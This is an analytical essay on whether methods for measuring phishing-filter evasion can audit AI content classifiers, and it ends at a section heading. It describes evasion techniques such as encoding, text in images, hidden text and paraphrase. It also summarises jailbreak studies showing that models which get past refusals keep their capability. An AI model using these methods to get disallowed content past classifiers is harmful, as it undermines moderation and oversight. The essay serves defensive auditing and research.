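# Can methods for measuring phishing-filter evasion be used to audit AI content classifiers?

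## How a filter and its recipient read the same message

A content filter is a program that decides whether to let a message, post or file through. Email filters are among the oldest in wide use. They began with spam and now also screen for phishing, which is mail that impersonates a trusted organisation to get passwords or money from the recipient. AI companies and online platforms run a newer kind called a content classifier, a model that labels text, images or both as allowed or disallowed under a policy. These classifiers screen social media posts, users' prompts to AI models, and the models' answers.

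Phishing filters and AI content classifiers are both open to evasion, a change of form that makes a filter miss disallowed content while the recipient can still use it. The recipient is the person or AI model that the content must ultimately work on. Email researchers measure evasion by counting how often phishing messages use a given technique and testing whether the technique is associated with a lower filter score. Can the same methods be used to audit an AI content classifier? And would each measurement still mean what it means in email if the people trying to get past the classifier want something different from what a phisher wants?

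### An email's path to the screen

In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied five companies that together receive more than 60 million emails a month. Commercial filters remove 17% of that mail as malicious or spam before any employee sees it.

The receiving server first checks the sender. It looks up whether the sending machine is on a list published by the domain's owner (SPF) and verifies a cryptographic signature (DKIM). It then confirms that at least one of those checks passed for the domain in the visible "From" line (DMARC). Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, write that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain, and they put content analysis outside the standard's scope. A phisher who owns a domain can therefore authorise its use and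 pass these checks.

Next the filter takes the message apart. Some parts may be encoded, meaning that their content is written in a different character or byte representation. Freed and Borenstein (1996) explain in *Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions (MIME) Part One* that older transport rules allowed only basic American text characters, in lines of at most 1,000, so a photograph could not be sent unencoded. Base64, one of the standard encodings, rewrites any data in a small set of plain characters and makes it about a third larger. Any program that follows the standard can recover the content, because a header names the encoding and each encoding has exactly one decoding procedure. The standard is also designed to prevent encodings inside encodings, because nesting obscures the structure of a message. However, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Measuring Modern Phishing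 Tactics* that phishers use Base64 against simple filters that skip the decoding, perhaps to save time.

Freed and Borenstein's *Media Types* (1996), the companion standard, also lets a sender include a plain text version and a formatted version of the same message in one email, plainest first. The recipient's mail program shows the last version it can display. Under the standard, all versions should carry the same information, but the format does not prevent a sender from making them differ. A filter that checked only the plain text would examine words that most recipients never see.

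The formatted version is usually HTML, the markup language of web pages. A parser turns the markup into a tree of headings, paragraphs, links and images. Two programs may read a message differently if its markup is malformed, meaning that the HTML or message structure breaks the standard. *Parsing HTML documents*, from WHATWG, the group that maintains HTML, specifies how a parser should handle broken markup but also allows a program to stop at the first error. According to Leanpub's *The HTML parser*, no browser stops there; browsers repair the page and continue. A strict parser in a security product and a lenient one in a mail program can therefore produce different documents from the same message.

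Apache SpamAssassin, a free and widely used filter, publishes notes for rule writers that show how it normalises content, or converts it to one standard form before examining it. For an ordinary "body" rule, the program decodes the message, renders the HTML as text and turns every run of spaces and line breaks into a single space. For a "rawbody" rule, it decodes the text but keeps the HTML tags and original spacing. Two rules in the same filter can therefore be applied to different versions of one email. The notes illustrate the need for normalisation with the German word "fügen". The "ü" takes one byte in an older Western European encoding and two in the newer UTF-8, so a rule written for one form misses the other unless the filter converts the text first.

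The filter adds up the scores of all the rules that match a message. If the total reaches a threshold, the message counts as spam. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* gives a default threshold of 5.0, describes it as quite aggressive, and advises internet providers to use something like 8.0 or 10.0. It also advises medical organisations to lower the scores of rules about drugs, since their legitimate mail often contains drug names. Commercial products add trained models to the rules. Microsoft's step-by-step guide to its email filter, Defender for Office 365, lists machine learning models that work on a message's header, body and links.

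Text inside a picture escapes all of this unless the filter uses optical character recognition (OCR) to extract it. SpamAssassin leaves this to an add-on. Apache SpamAssassin's *ExtractText* explains that the add-on passes images and documents to outside tools and treats the text they return as the text of the message, within limits on the number of parts and the time spent. Dalmiere and colleagues point out that OCR can make mistakes when image quality is poor, backgrounds are complex or fonts are non-standard, and that running it on a large volume of mail takes considerable computing power.

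The filter checks links separately, either by comparing them with lists of known bad addresses or by opening them in an isolated environment to see what loads. Some phishing sites recognise the scanner and serve it a harmless page. Boulila and colleagues call this cloaking and distinguish it from evasion within the message itself. A page can also change after the message is delivered, which is one reason to check again later. Microsoft rechecks links when the recipient clicks them and can remove delivered mail from a mailbox.

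If the filter lets the message through, the recipient's mail program processes it again from the beginning, using its own code rather than the filter's. It decodes the parts, picks which version to show, repairs the HTML and displays the result.

### A post's or prompt's path to a verdict

An AI content classifier can process only what another program first extracts from a message. A social media post, for example, may have a caption, a photograph and a video with sound. OpenAI's moderation model accepts text and images but not audio, according to OpenAI's *Moderation*, so a developer who wants to screen speech has to transcribe it first or use another tool. OpenAI also tells developers to check which categories of harm apply to text, to images or to both. A modality shift, which moves content from one medium to another (from text into an image, say), can therefore change which categories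 the classifier applies.

Next, the developer may normalise the input, for example by converting all text to one character encoding, removing invisible characters, or running OCR on images. An encoded email part has a header that names its encoding, but a prompt has no such header, and a user may write in any code that the receiving AI model can decode. The developer therefore has to guess which decodings to try, with no standard that defines a complete list.

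The next step is tokenisation, which splits text into the units a model reads. These units, or tokens, are typically words or pieces of words, and the model receives each one as a number. Two strings that look identical on a screen can produce different tokens if one contains an invisible character. The classifier may well have met such variation in training and give both strings the same score, but this is not guaranteed. Dalmiere and colleagues guess that phishers put long invisible strings without spaces in emails because a filter might treat each string as a single enormous token, which would upset its statistics. They did not test this.

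The model computes scores from the tokens or the image. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), its classifier returns one overall flag, a flag and a score for each category, and, where relevant, the type of input that triggered the category. The developer uses these results to reach a verdict. In an example from NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a chatbot declines to continue if the overall flag is on or if the violence score exceeds 0.5, a cut-off the developer can change. Refusal is one possible action, and OpenAI suggests filtering the content, sending it to a reviewer or acting against the account that submitted it.

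The moderation scores are not comparable with SpamAssassin's. SpamAssassin adds up points with no fixed maximum, whereas the Mozilla.ai documentation page *openai moderation* describes each category's score as a probability, which cannot exceed 1. A one-point drop is therefore modest in SpamAssassin but the largest possible in a moderation score.

### Where the two readings part

Most evasion works because the filter examines one representation of the content and the recipient uses another. Dalmiere and colleagues therefore had an analyst view each phishing email both as source code and as a mail program displays it. Large differences between the two were one of the main signs of evasion.

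A filter without OCR misses text in an image that the recipient can read. A filter can also process invisible text that the recipient never sees. In 2021, Microsoft's threat intelligence team described phishing campaigns that used invisible characters, or letters at font size zero, to break up words that a filter might look for. The team noted that both features also have legitimate uses, such as in line breaking and page layout. A difference between a message's source and its display is therefore a reason to look closer, and researchers disagree about what should count as evasion in borderline cases.

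This account fits rewording less well. When someone paraphrases a disallowed request, the filter and the recipient get the same characters and both decode and parse them correctly, but they differ in how much of the meaning they extract. Even if "representation" is stretched to cover the inside of a model, better normalisation will not close that gap.

The recipient's abilities limit how far content can be changed and still work. AI classifiers are used in three settings, each with a different recipient.

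| Setting | What the filter examines | Recipient | The content still works if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Message source, attachments and links | A person using a mail program | The person can read it and act on it |
| Platform moderation | Text and images extracted from a post | People who read the post | Those people understand it |
| Prompt screening | The user's input to an AI model | The AI model | The model can recover the request |
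| Output screening | Text or images that the model has produced | A person or a program | The person can understand it or the program can process it |

Platform moderation is the closest to email. The readers are people, usually strangers to the author. Like a phisher, the author has to keep the message readable, because a post that looks like gibberish will not persuade or insult many of them.

In prompt screening, the content has to work on a model, and no person needs to understand it. The model may recover text from forms that a person would give up trying to read, and it may be far more capable than the classifier that screens its input. An analyst who opens the item and looks at it, as Dalmiere and colleagues did with email, would be checking whether a person can read it rather than whether the model can.

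The recipient changes again in output screening, where the model writes the content and the user receives it. Often the user asked for the content and is willing to spend time on it. If the recipient is a program, the output may never appear on a screen. OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores together with a generated response, so one application can screen both the prompt, which goes to the model, and the answer, which goes to the user or a program.

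### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Two error rates describe how well any of these filters works. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of disallowed items that the filter lets through. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of allowed items that it flags.

Suppose a filter receives 100 phishing messages and 900 ordinary ones. With its threshold at 5, it flags 90 of the phishing messages and 27 of the ordinary ones, for a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 3%. If the administrator raises the threshold to 8, the same filter flags only 75 phishing messages and 9 ordinary ones, so the miss rate rises to 25% and the false alarm rate falls to 1%. A miss rate is little evidence of a filter's quality without the threshold and false alarm rate, since a filter could reach a miss rate of 0% by flagging every message.

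Calculating either rate also requires knowing the correct label for every item. The 17% that filters remove at the companies in the study by Boulila and colleagues is not a detection rate, because the total number of malicious messages is unknown. Employees there report about 14,000 delivered messages a month as suspicious, but no one can count the malicious messages that nobody recognised. A miss by one filter also does not necessarily lead to harm, because other defences may stop the message.

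Whether a change of form alters the filter's verdict also depends on the threshold. If a technique takes one point off a message's score and the threshold is 5, a phishing email that would have scored 5.6 scores 4.6 and gets through, while one that would have scored 12 scores 11 and stays blocked. At a threshold of 8, the technique changes neither verdict, because the first email would have got through anyway and the second still scores above 8.

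## What counts as evading a filter

Suppose a filter blocks an email that asks for the recipient's bank password. The sender puts the same words in a picture, the filter lets the new message through, and the recipient reads it. This is evasion because three conditions hold:

1. The content breaks the policy that the filter enforces.
2. Its form changes the filter's verdict. The filter would flag the same content in a plain form but lets this version through.
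3. The recipient can still use it.

The plain form is only a point of comparison, and the sender need never have written it.

Other definitions emphasise different conditions. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an evasion attack as creating samples whose classification the attacker can change at will, often with a very small alteration. It dates such attacks on spam filters to 2004 and adds that altered text must keep its meaning. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019), which is mainly about malicious software, requires an altered program to keep its function, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive any processing that comes before the model. The last requirement also applies to email. If a filter's normalisation removes invisible characters before scoring, adding them does not change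 the verdict and so does not evade the filter. A technique that lowers a message's score but leaves it above the threshold also fails to evade the filter.

Disallowed content can also get through without evasion. If a phishing email in ordinary text scores 4 against a threshold of 5, the filter has missed it, and better decoding or OCR would not help. In other cases, people object to a post that the policy permits. The filter is right to pass it, and the remedy is to rewrite the policy.

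Changing a text's form can also ruin its content. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two programs that swap words for synonyms until a classifier changes its verdict. In one film review, a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's verdict changed from positive to negative, and a human reader might well agree with the new one. People rated from 1 to 5 whether such changes preserved the meaning, and the two programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70, against a proposed minimum of 4. With stricter checks on meaning and grammar, one program's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. If nobody checks the altered texts, most of the evasions in a reported rate may therefore be texts whose content was ruined.

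### Intent and accident

None of the three conditions requires intent. If a phisher carelessly leaves a tag unclosed in a template and this makes a filter miss the link, the case meets all three. An auditor of the filter should count it, because the weakness is real and someone else could exploit it on purpose. A researcher describing phishers' tactics should count it only if there is some evidence that the sender meant it.

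That evidence is hard to get. Dalmiere and colleagues describe the malformed HTML in the phishing emails they studied as deliberate, but they inferred this from the messages and could not ask the senders. They also write that capital letters in HTML tags serve no legitimate purpose. This seems too strong, because some older editing programs wrote tags in capitals, which HTML allows. The capitals may show only that the sender's software was old.

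Hidden text is usually harder to explain as an accident. In *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*, Betts, Biddle and colleagues (2024) looked for text that a filter could extract from an email but the recipient could not see. They used an archive of spam sent to decoy addresses and stored exactly as it arrived. They produced two lists of words for each message. For the "Mail Filter View", they stripped the HTML tags from the source. For the "Recipient View", they ran OCR on a screenshot of the message displayed in a browser.

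The researchers compared the lists using Jaccard distance, the share of the different words in the two lists that appear in only one of them. If the source contains 50 different words and only 40 of them appear on the screen, the distance is 10/50, or 0.2. The researchers then inspected 984 emails from 2003 to 2018 by hand and found concealed text in 370. Of these, 214 contained whole blocks of hidden text (such as passages from books), 186 contained hidden characters inside words, and 23 contained hidden extra words. Some emails had more than one kind.

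The distance was a useful but rough guide to concealment. It averaged 0.22 in emails with concealed text and 0.07 in the others. Flagging every email with a distance of 0.2 or more would have missed 156 of the 370 emails with concealed text (42%), partly because a few hidden characters barely change the word lists. It would also have wrongly flagged 15% of the other emails.

A passage from a book, hidden from the recipient, is good evidence that the sender meant to evade a filter. It is weaker evidence that the email did so, because Betts and colleagues did not run the emails through a filter to see whether the hidden text changed the verdict. They also had no legitimate mail for comparison, and ordinary newsletters sometimes hide a line of preview text for the inbox. Before sampling, they excluded 34,732 emails with encoding errors and 134,686 with instructions that only certain Microsoft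 programs follow, because they could not be sure what the recipient would have seen. It is probably hardest to tell accident from evasion in emails like these.

### Cases that test the definition

Base64 is a normal part of email, so using it in a phishing message is evasion only if the filter fails to decode it. If the filter decodes it, the encoded and plain versions get the same verdict. Dalmiere and colleagues looked for encoding in odd places, such as on a short string or a web address. This helps in guessing what the sender intended, but it doesn't show whether the encoding got the message past the filter.

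A legitimate newsletter with broken HTML is not evasion, because its content is allowed. If the filter blocks it, that is a false alarm. But the same broken tags can appear in a phishing email. Researchers can't tell whether the tags are a sign of phishing without knowing how common they are in legitimate mail. Dalmiere and colleagues labelled only phishing emails, so their labels can't settle this.

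Suppose a platform bans a slogan, and its classifier flags the slogan in typed posts but not in a meme. The three conditions hold, although the meme's author didn't move the words from another format. Memes normally have captions on pictures. The platform should count the meme when it tests how well the classifier reads images, but not when it counts users who are trying to get past moderation.

Phishing emails often have no original version that was altered to get past the filter. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes attackers who must get one particular item past a system from those who can send anything that contains what they need. A phisher can design an email as a picture from the start. A tester who wanted to know whether the picture helped the email get past the filter would have to write a plain-text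 version to compare it with.

**Coded slang.** With slang, it can be unclear which form is the plain one. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) defines algospeak as language that speakers deliberately alter so that intended readers can recover the meaning but automated moderation is less likely to detect it. A new code word for a banned topic easily meets the three conditions, but it may in time become the usual name for the topic. If the classifier still does not recognise it then, that is closer to an ordinary miss, because the code word is now the plain form.

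Meanings also change in the other direction, when something innocent acquires a coded use. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how quickly this happens in videos that promote eating disorders. Korean pop imagery, for example, was less associated with such videos before the early 2020s. Most people who post that imagery are presumably just fans. Labels for this kind of material therefore need a date, and labellers need some knowledge of the community. Without it, they could flag innocent posts or miss coded ones.

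**Softened paraphrase.** Suppose a policy bans false medical claims, and a user rewrites "this vaccine kills one in ten people" as "I would like to know more about this vaccine's side effects". The classifier correctly passes the new version because the false claim is gone. The three conditions apply to the version the recipient gets, so a tester has to check the reworded text against the policy instead of reusing the original's label. A rewrite such as "Funny how many people die after that vaccine" is harder to judge because the answer depends on how the policy treats insinuation, and careful reviewers might disagree.

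### The technique classes in both fields

Five classes of technique cover most of what email researchers describe, together with the rewording that moderators meet on social media.

| Technique class | Trace in an email | What undoes it for the recipient | Counterpart for an AI classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | A header that names the encoding | The mail program decodes it automatically | Partial: a prompt has no such header, and the receiving model must work out the code |
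| Image-embedded text | A picture with little machine-readable text around it | Nothing; the person reads the picture | Close: posts and prompts can also contain pictures |
| Malformed markup | Errors that a strict parser can list | The mail program repairs the markup | Missing for plain text; partial for web pages and documents |
| Hidden text | Words in the source that do not appear on the screen | The mail program leaves them off the screen | Partial: invisible characters can occur in any text, but a receiving model may process them too |
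| Paraphrase | No structural trace | The person understands the new wording | Close: the filter has to recognise the same meaning in new words |

The largest gap in the email method is that it misses paraphrase. Dalmiere and colleagues identified techniques by three signs: differences between an email's source and its display, suspicious characters, and departures from the standards for email and HTML. A well-written paraphrase has none of these signs, so an analyst using their criteria would not record it, however many phishing emails they read. Paraphrase is also not among their ten technique classes. To find paraphrases, a researcher has to compare meanings, usually by rewording content that the filter is known to flag.

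Malformed markup is easy to count in email but often irrelevant to an AI classifier, because people normally submit posts and prompts as plain text and the platform's software builds the page around it. It matters when a classifier screens web pages that an AI model has retrieved or documents that a user has uploaded. As in email, the classifier's parser and the recipient's may repair the same broken file differently.

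Hidden text can stop working when the recipient is a model. The spam in the archive relied on a mail program to keep the extra words off the screen. A model that receives the raw text also receives those words, which may degrade its output as much as the filter's.

### What a person or a model can still use

When the mail program successfully decodes a message and repairs its HTML, encoding and malformed markup take the person no extra effort to read. But Dalmiere and colleagues found some phishing emails with HTML so broken that they also displayed badly. For the attack to work, the person must be able to read the message despite anything the program cannot undo, and must not become suspicious.

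Other human recipients tolerate more alteration than the target of a phishing email, because they have a reason to cooperate with the sender. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of an illegal stream of a boxing match, which the streamer crops or otherwise alters so that a copyright filter does not recognise it. The viewers can tell that the picture looks odd, but they put up with it because they want to watch the fight. Members of a group who share coded posts are likewise willing to learn the code.

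Fillies and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off for social media. As an author alters a message more heavily, the classifier becomes less likely to detect it, but fewer people understand it. They model both declines as S-shaped curves and focus on the point beyond which most readers lose the meaning. That point varies by audience, because readers who share more background with the author can follow heavier changes. The author's reach depends on the share of readers who understand the message multiplied by the chance that the classifier misses it. If 80% understand and the classifier misses half of such messages, the product is 0.40. If further changes raise the miss rate to 90% but only 30% of readers still understand, it falls to 0.27.

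The test used 700 altered versions of 20 false statements about COVID-19. Seven language models acted both as detectors and as stand-ins for readers. As the changes increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and technique, and the recovery of meaning fell in 33. No people took part, so the experiment does not show at what point human readers can no longer understand the text. The measure of understanding was also strict, because a model had to restore the original words almost exactly, whereas a reader can understand a paraphrase without guessing what it replaced.

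An AI model that receives a message may easily understand text that a person could not. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, were trying to shorten text for AI models, not to evade filters. They had a model compress ten long passages into a dense notation that ignores ordinary grammar, then asked university students and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro three questions about each passage. The students answered less accurately when they worked from the notation, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high.

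This ability varies from model to model. In another test in the same study, a DeepSeek model kept about 96% of its usual accuracy on text compressed by GPT-5.4, but only about 74% on text compressed by a Kimi model. The notation was also less predictable to other language models than normal prose, by a factor of more than ten. A filter could in principle use this to spot unusual text, but it would have to avoid flagging computer code, rare languages and other harmless material that may also look unusual.

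People can sometimes read altered text better than models can. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports that when Chinese idioms and English words were altered in ways that people could still read easily, the accuracy of models that process images and text fell sharply. Such a change could count as evasion in a social media post, where the readers are people, but in a prompt it might ruin the request because the receiving model could not read it.

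### How much usefulness the content loses

Usability is a matter of degree, and researchers have measured it most directly for AI models. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) separately measured whether a model answers at all after someone gets past its safeguards and whether the answer is any good, which earlier tests had often conflated. Judging the quality of a harmful answer takes expertise, so they mostly used mathematics and multiple-choice biosecurity questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions, applied eight published methods of getting past the refusal, and marked the answers.

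They measure the share of the original accuracy that is lost. If a model normally answers 90% of the questions correctly and gets 63% right after the change, it has lost 27 of 90 points, or 30%. The loss ranged from almost nothing to 92%, even among methods that got past the refusal about equally often. Those methods would have received similar scores on a test that recorded only whether the model answered.

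Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreak methods at Anthropic on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason, partly because stronger models can decode text that weaker ones cannot. The researchers advise developers not to count on a meaningful loss of capability when they argue that a model is safe, and they expect future models to retain even more of their capability.

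These averages cover 28 methods, only 19 of which encoded the text. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, so the figures describe a persistent user more than a casual one. The loss also varied by task. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that relied mainly on recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% on average. An auditor who wants to know whether altered content is still usable therefore has to test it on the model that will receive it and on the kind of task the user wants done.

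## What a study of 386 phishing emails measured

In one set of phishing emails, Dalmiere and colleagues counted how often each of ten techniques appeared, looked at which ones appeared together, and tested whether emails with a given technique got lower scores from SpamAssassin.

The emails date from 2024 and come from Signal Spam, a French service to which people report unwanted mail, so the set contains only phishing that somebody recognised and bothered to report. Trained analysts went through the emails by hand and recorded the techniques in each one. The sample size follows a standard formula for estimating a percentage:

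n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here e is the margin of error, z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and p is the share the researcher expects to find. Setting p at 0.5 is cautious because it gives the largest sample. For a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 384.16, so 385 emails are enough, and the study has 386.

A sample of 386 emails is adequate for estimating how often a common technique appears. If 47% of the sample contains it, the true share among similar emails is probably between 42% and 52%. The sample is much less useful for a rare technique. If a technique appears in only one of the 386 emails, its true share could be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.4%, or one email in 70. The formula also doesn't cover pairs of techniques or effects on a score, which usually take more data to estimate than a simple percentage does.

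### How common each technique was

Text in an image was the most common technique, found in 47.0% of the emails. Base64 encoding appeared in 31.2% and invalid HTML in 28.8%. "Excluded text", where the plain text version of an email leaves out or replaces what the formatted version shows, appeared in 21.0%. Meaningful text hidden from the recipient appeared in 15.3%, and long invisible strings of random characters in 15.1%. The other four techniques were words split up by HTML tags, tags in capital letters, characters that look like other characters (a "homograph attack"), and a harmful payload in an attachment.

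The six largest shares add up to 158%, so many of the emails must contain more than one technique.

These figures show how often phishers use each technique, not how well it evades filters. A technique can be common because it takes little effort or because a popular phishing kit includes it. Phishers may also put text in an image just to make a fake bank notice look more real. A technique could remain common among the emails sent even if a filter caught every email that used it.

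A prevalence figure also depends on which emails a researcher counts in the denominator. When Betts and colleagues prepared their spam archive, they found that 4.96 million of 8.26 million emails had no displayable HTML and so could not use HTML to hide text. If 10% of the remaining emails hid text, they would make up only 4% of the whole archive. Both figures would be correct, so anyone comparing two studies has to check that they used the same kind of denominator.

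### Which techniques occur together

Dalmiere and colleagues argue that phishers deliberately combine techniques to get past several layers of a filter. Testing this requires knowing how often the techniques would occur together by chance. Text in an image appears in 47.0% of the emails and excluded text in 21.0%. If phishers chose the two techniques independently, both would appear in 0.470 × 0.210 = 9.9% of the emails, or about 38 emails.

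Lift is the observed overlap divided by this expected overlap. A lift of 1 means that two techniques occur together as often as chance predicts, a lift of 2 means twice as often, and a lift below 1 means less often.

The study reports a "normalized co-occurrence" of 0.33 for text in an image and excluded text. This cannot be a share of all 386 emails, because only 21% of them contain excluded text. If it means that 33% of the emails with text in an image also have excluded text, then about 60 emails have both, and the lift is 0.33 / 0.21, or 1.6. If it means that 33% of the emails with excluded text also have text in an image, then only about 27 emails have both. Since 47% of all the emails have text in an image, the lift is then 0.33 / 0.47, or 0.7. Chance would usually produce between 30 and 46 emails with both, so 0.33 is good evidence that phishers combine the two techniques under the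 first reading, and good evidence that they tend not to under the second.

The figure could also be the Jaccard similarity, which is the share of emails with at least one of the two techniques that have both. Betts and colleagues used the corresponding Jaccard distance, 1 minus the similarity, to compare word lists. On this reading, about 65 emails have both techniques, and the lift is 1.7. This reading best fits the researchers' discussion of one figure for each pair, because the other two shares normally differ depending on which technique comes first.

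The table gives the lift for six pairs, calculated from the reported prevalence and co-occurrence figures, for each possible denominator.

| Pair | Reported figure | Lift if the denominator is emails with the more common technique | Lift if it is emails with the less common technique | Lift if it is emails with either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in image, excluded text | 0.33 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
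| Invisible text, long invisible strings | 0.31 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Invalid HTML, text in image | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Invalid HTML, invisible text | 0.26 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Invalid HTML, long invisible strings | 0.25 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Base64, text in image | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Whichever denominator is right, the two kinds of hidden text occur together at least twice as often as chance predicts, and Base64 and text in an image occur together less often than chance predicts. Dalmiere and colleagues say phishers combine Base64 and image text with some regularity, but both techniques are so common that chance alone would put them together in about 57 emails, and the reported 0.16 corresponds to between 19 and 42. Perhaps an email whose message is in a picture has less text to encode.

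Even a high lift is weak evidence of a deliberate combination. Someone who puts the whole message in a picture has little to write in the plain-text version, so that choice alone may cause a mismatch between the versions. An email-building tool could also produce both features by default. Ten techniques make 45 pairs, so if a researcher tests every pair at the usual 5% level, about two will look significant even if none of the techniques are related.

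### Emails that are copies of each other

All of these calculations treat each email as a separate decision by a separate phisher, but often it isn't. One template can go out thousands of times, and every copy repeats the same combination of techniques.

In *Beyond Isolated Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied 721 password-stealing emails that had got past the filters at five organisations between March 2024 and August 2025. They compared every pair of emails on 17 features, including the date, the sender's network, the wording of the message and the code of the web page it linked to. They then linked pairs that were similar enough on their strongest matches, which produced 27 clusters. The ten largest contained 664 of the emails (92.1%), and the largest had 291.

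Boulila and colleagues do not claim that each cluster is a real campaign. Their method links emails in chains, so the first and last emails in the largest cluster, sent more than a year apart, have little directly in common. A more conventional clustering method found 87 clusters and left 141 emails unassigned. The number of separate sources is therefore uncertain, but by either method it is far below 721. These emails were also supposed to be the targeted kind that go to only a few people, so ordinary mass phishing probably contains even more duplication.

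A single large campaign can make hidden text look widespread when researchers count messages instead of campaigns. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes one retail-themed phishing attack that included more than a million emails with hidden text, detected since April of that year.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which measures how much information a sample loses when its members resemble each other. For groups of equal size, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of emails in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between emails in the same group. If the 386 emails came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the sample would give as much information as about 70 independent emails. The margin of error on a share near 50% would grow from 5 percentage points to almost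 12.

Those values are invented, and the real ones might be less extreme, but the problem also affects the overlap figures. If 30 of the emails that combine two techniques came from one template, they would be evidence of one phisher's habit. Researchers could address this by grouping similar emails, then reporting what share of emails and what share of groups use each technique.

### Techniques and SpamAssassin scores

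For the third measurement, Dalmiere and colleagues ran each email through SpamAssassin 4.0.1, with rules updated in spring 2025. The emails were from 2024, so their scores may differ from what a filter would have given them on the day they arrived.

They then fitted a linear regression, which predicts the score from the techniques in the email:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₀x₁₀ + error

Each x stands for one technique, and the regression estimates each coefficient b. The aim is to compare emails that differ in one technique while holding the other nine constant, because techniques overlap. If emails with invisible text also tended to have invalid HTML, simply comparing averages would mix up their effects.

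The researchers set x to +1 when an email has a technique and −1 when it doesn't. The two values are 2 apart, so the gap in score is twice the coefficient. Invalid HTML has a coefficient of 1.11, so emails with invalid HTML scored about 2.2 points higher than otherwise similar emails without it. The table shows all ten gaps, with the published coefficients and intervals doubled.

| Technique | Gap in score, present versus absent | 95% interval for the gap | p-value |
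|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid HTML | +2.22 | +1.30 to +3.08 | below 0.001 |
| Long invisible strings | +1.88 | −5.70 to +6.58 | 0.107 |
| Invisible text | +1.70 | −2.58 to +9.36 | 0.144 |
| Words split by tags | +0.16 | −1.36 to +1.66 | 0.813 |
| Payload in attachment | +0.08 | −4.94 to +0.66 | 0.973 |
| Capitalised tags | +0.02 | −1.68 to +1.56 | 0.983 |
| Excluded text | −0.30 | −0.98 to +0.42 | 0.384 |
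| Text in image | −0.58 | −1.24 to +0.02 | 0.046 |
| Homograph attack | −1.82 | −5.88 to −1.24 | 0.480 |
| Base64 | −1.94 | −2.58 to −1.34 | below 0.001 |

An email without any techniques has −1 in every position, so its predicted score is the intercept, b₀ = 4.23, minus all ten coefficients, or about 3.5. Adding only Base64 lowers the prediction to 1.6, and adding only invalid HTML raises it to 5.7, which is above SpamAssassin's default threshold of 5.0. The model adds the two effects, so it predicts about 3.8 for an email with both. In a real filter, the combined effect could be quite different from the sum, for example if broken markup stopped the filter from finding the encoded text.

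Together the ten techniques account for 48.6% of the variation in scores, which is a lot for a model that uses no information about the sender, the links or what the message says. But the techniques may occur alongside other features that affect the scores, so they don't necessarily cause half of the variation.

Apache's published test statistics help put these gaps in proportion. Across 1,025,152 messages, spam averaged a score of 11.9 and legitimate mail −1.0. At the default threshold, SpamAssassin missed 17.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the legitimate mail. The missed spam averaged 1.8. If Base64 does lower scores by 1.9 points, a Base64-encoded email with that average score would have scored 3.7 without the encoding and still got through. This comparison is rough because the test covered spam in general and used an older version of the filter.

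With the previous rules and scores, SpamAssassin missed 50.0% of the same spam in that test, which is a reason not to generalise from one version.

### Which of the gaps are reliable

Dalmiere and colleagues estimated the uncertainty using a bootstrap with 50,000 repetitions. Each repetition usually draws a new sample of 386 emails from the original 386, with some emails repeated and others left out, and fits the regression again. If a coefficient barely changes from one sample to the next, the estimate is stable. The bootstrap does not solve the problem of copied emails, because it draws individual emails as if they were independent. Drawing whole campaigns would give a fairer and probably wider range for each coefficient.

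Only Base64 and invalid HTML gave clear results. Their intervals are well away from zero, and both results would still be significant after a strict correction for testing ten techniques at once.

The reduction for text in an image has a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, but its confidence interval just includes zero. With ten tests, one of the simplest corrections lowers the cut-off to 0.005, which this result would not meet. The researchers call the reduction significant, but "suggestive" seems more accurate.

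The homograph row is best ignored because its results are inconsistent. Its interval excludes zero, which normally indicates a significant result, but its p-value of 0.480 is not significant. This is probably because only one email in the data used the technique. About 37% of ordinary bootstrap samples would leave that email out and so have no homograph emails to compare with the rest.

The two kinds of hidden text each appear in nearly 60 emails. Both are associated with higher scores on average, but the intervals are so wide that the true difference could be large in either direction. This is probably partly because the two techniques so often occur together, which makes it hard for a regression to separate them. A few emails with extreme scores could also widen the intervals. The study is therefore not evidence that hiding text makes no difference.

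### Why a lower score may have another cause

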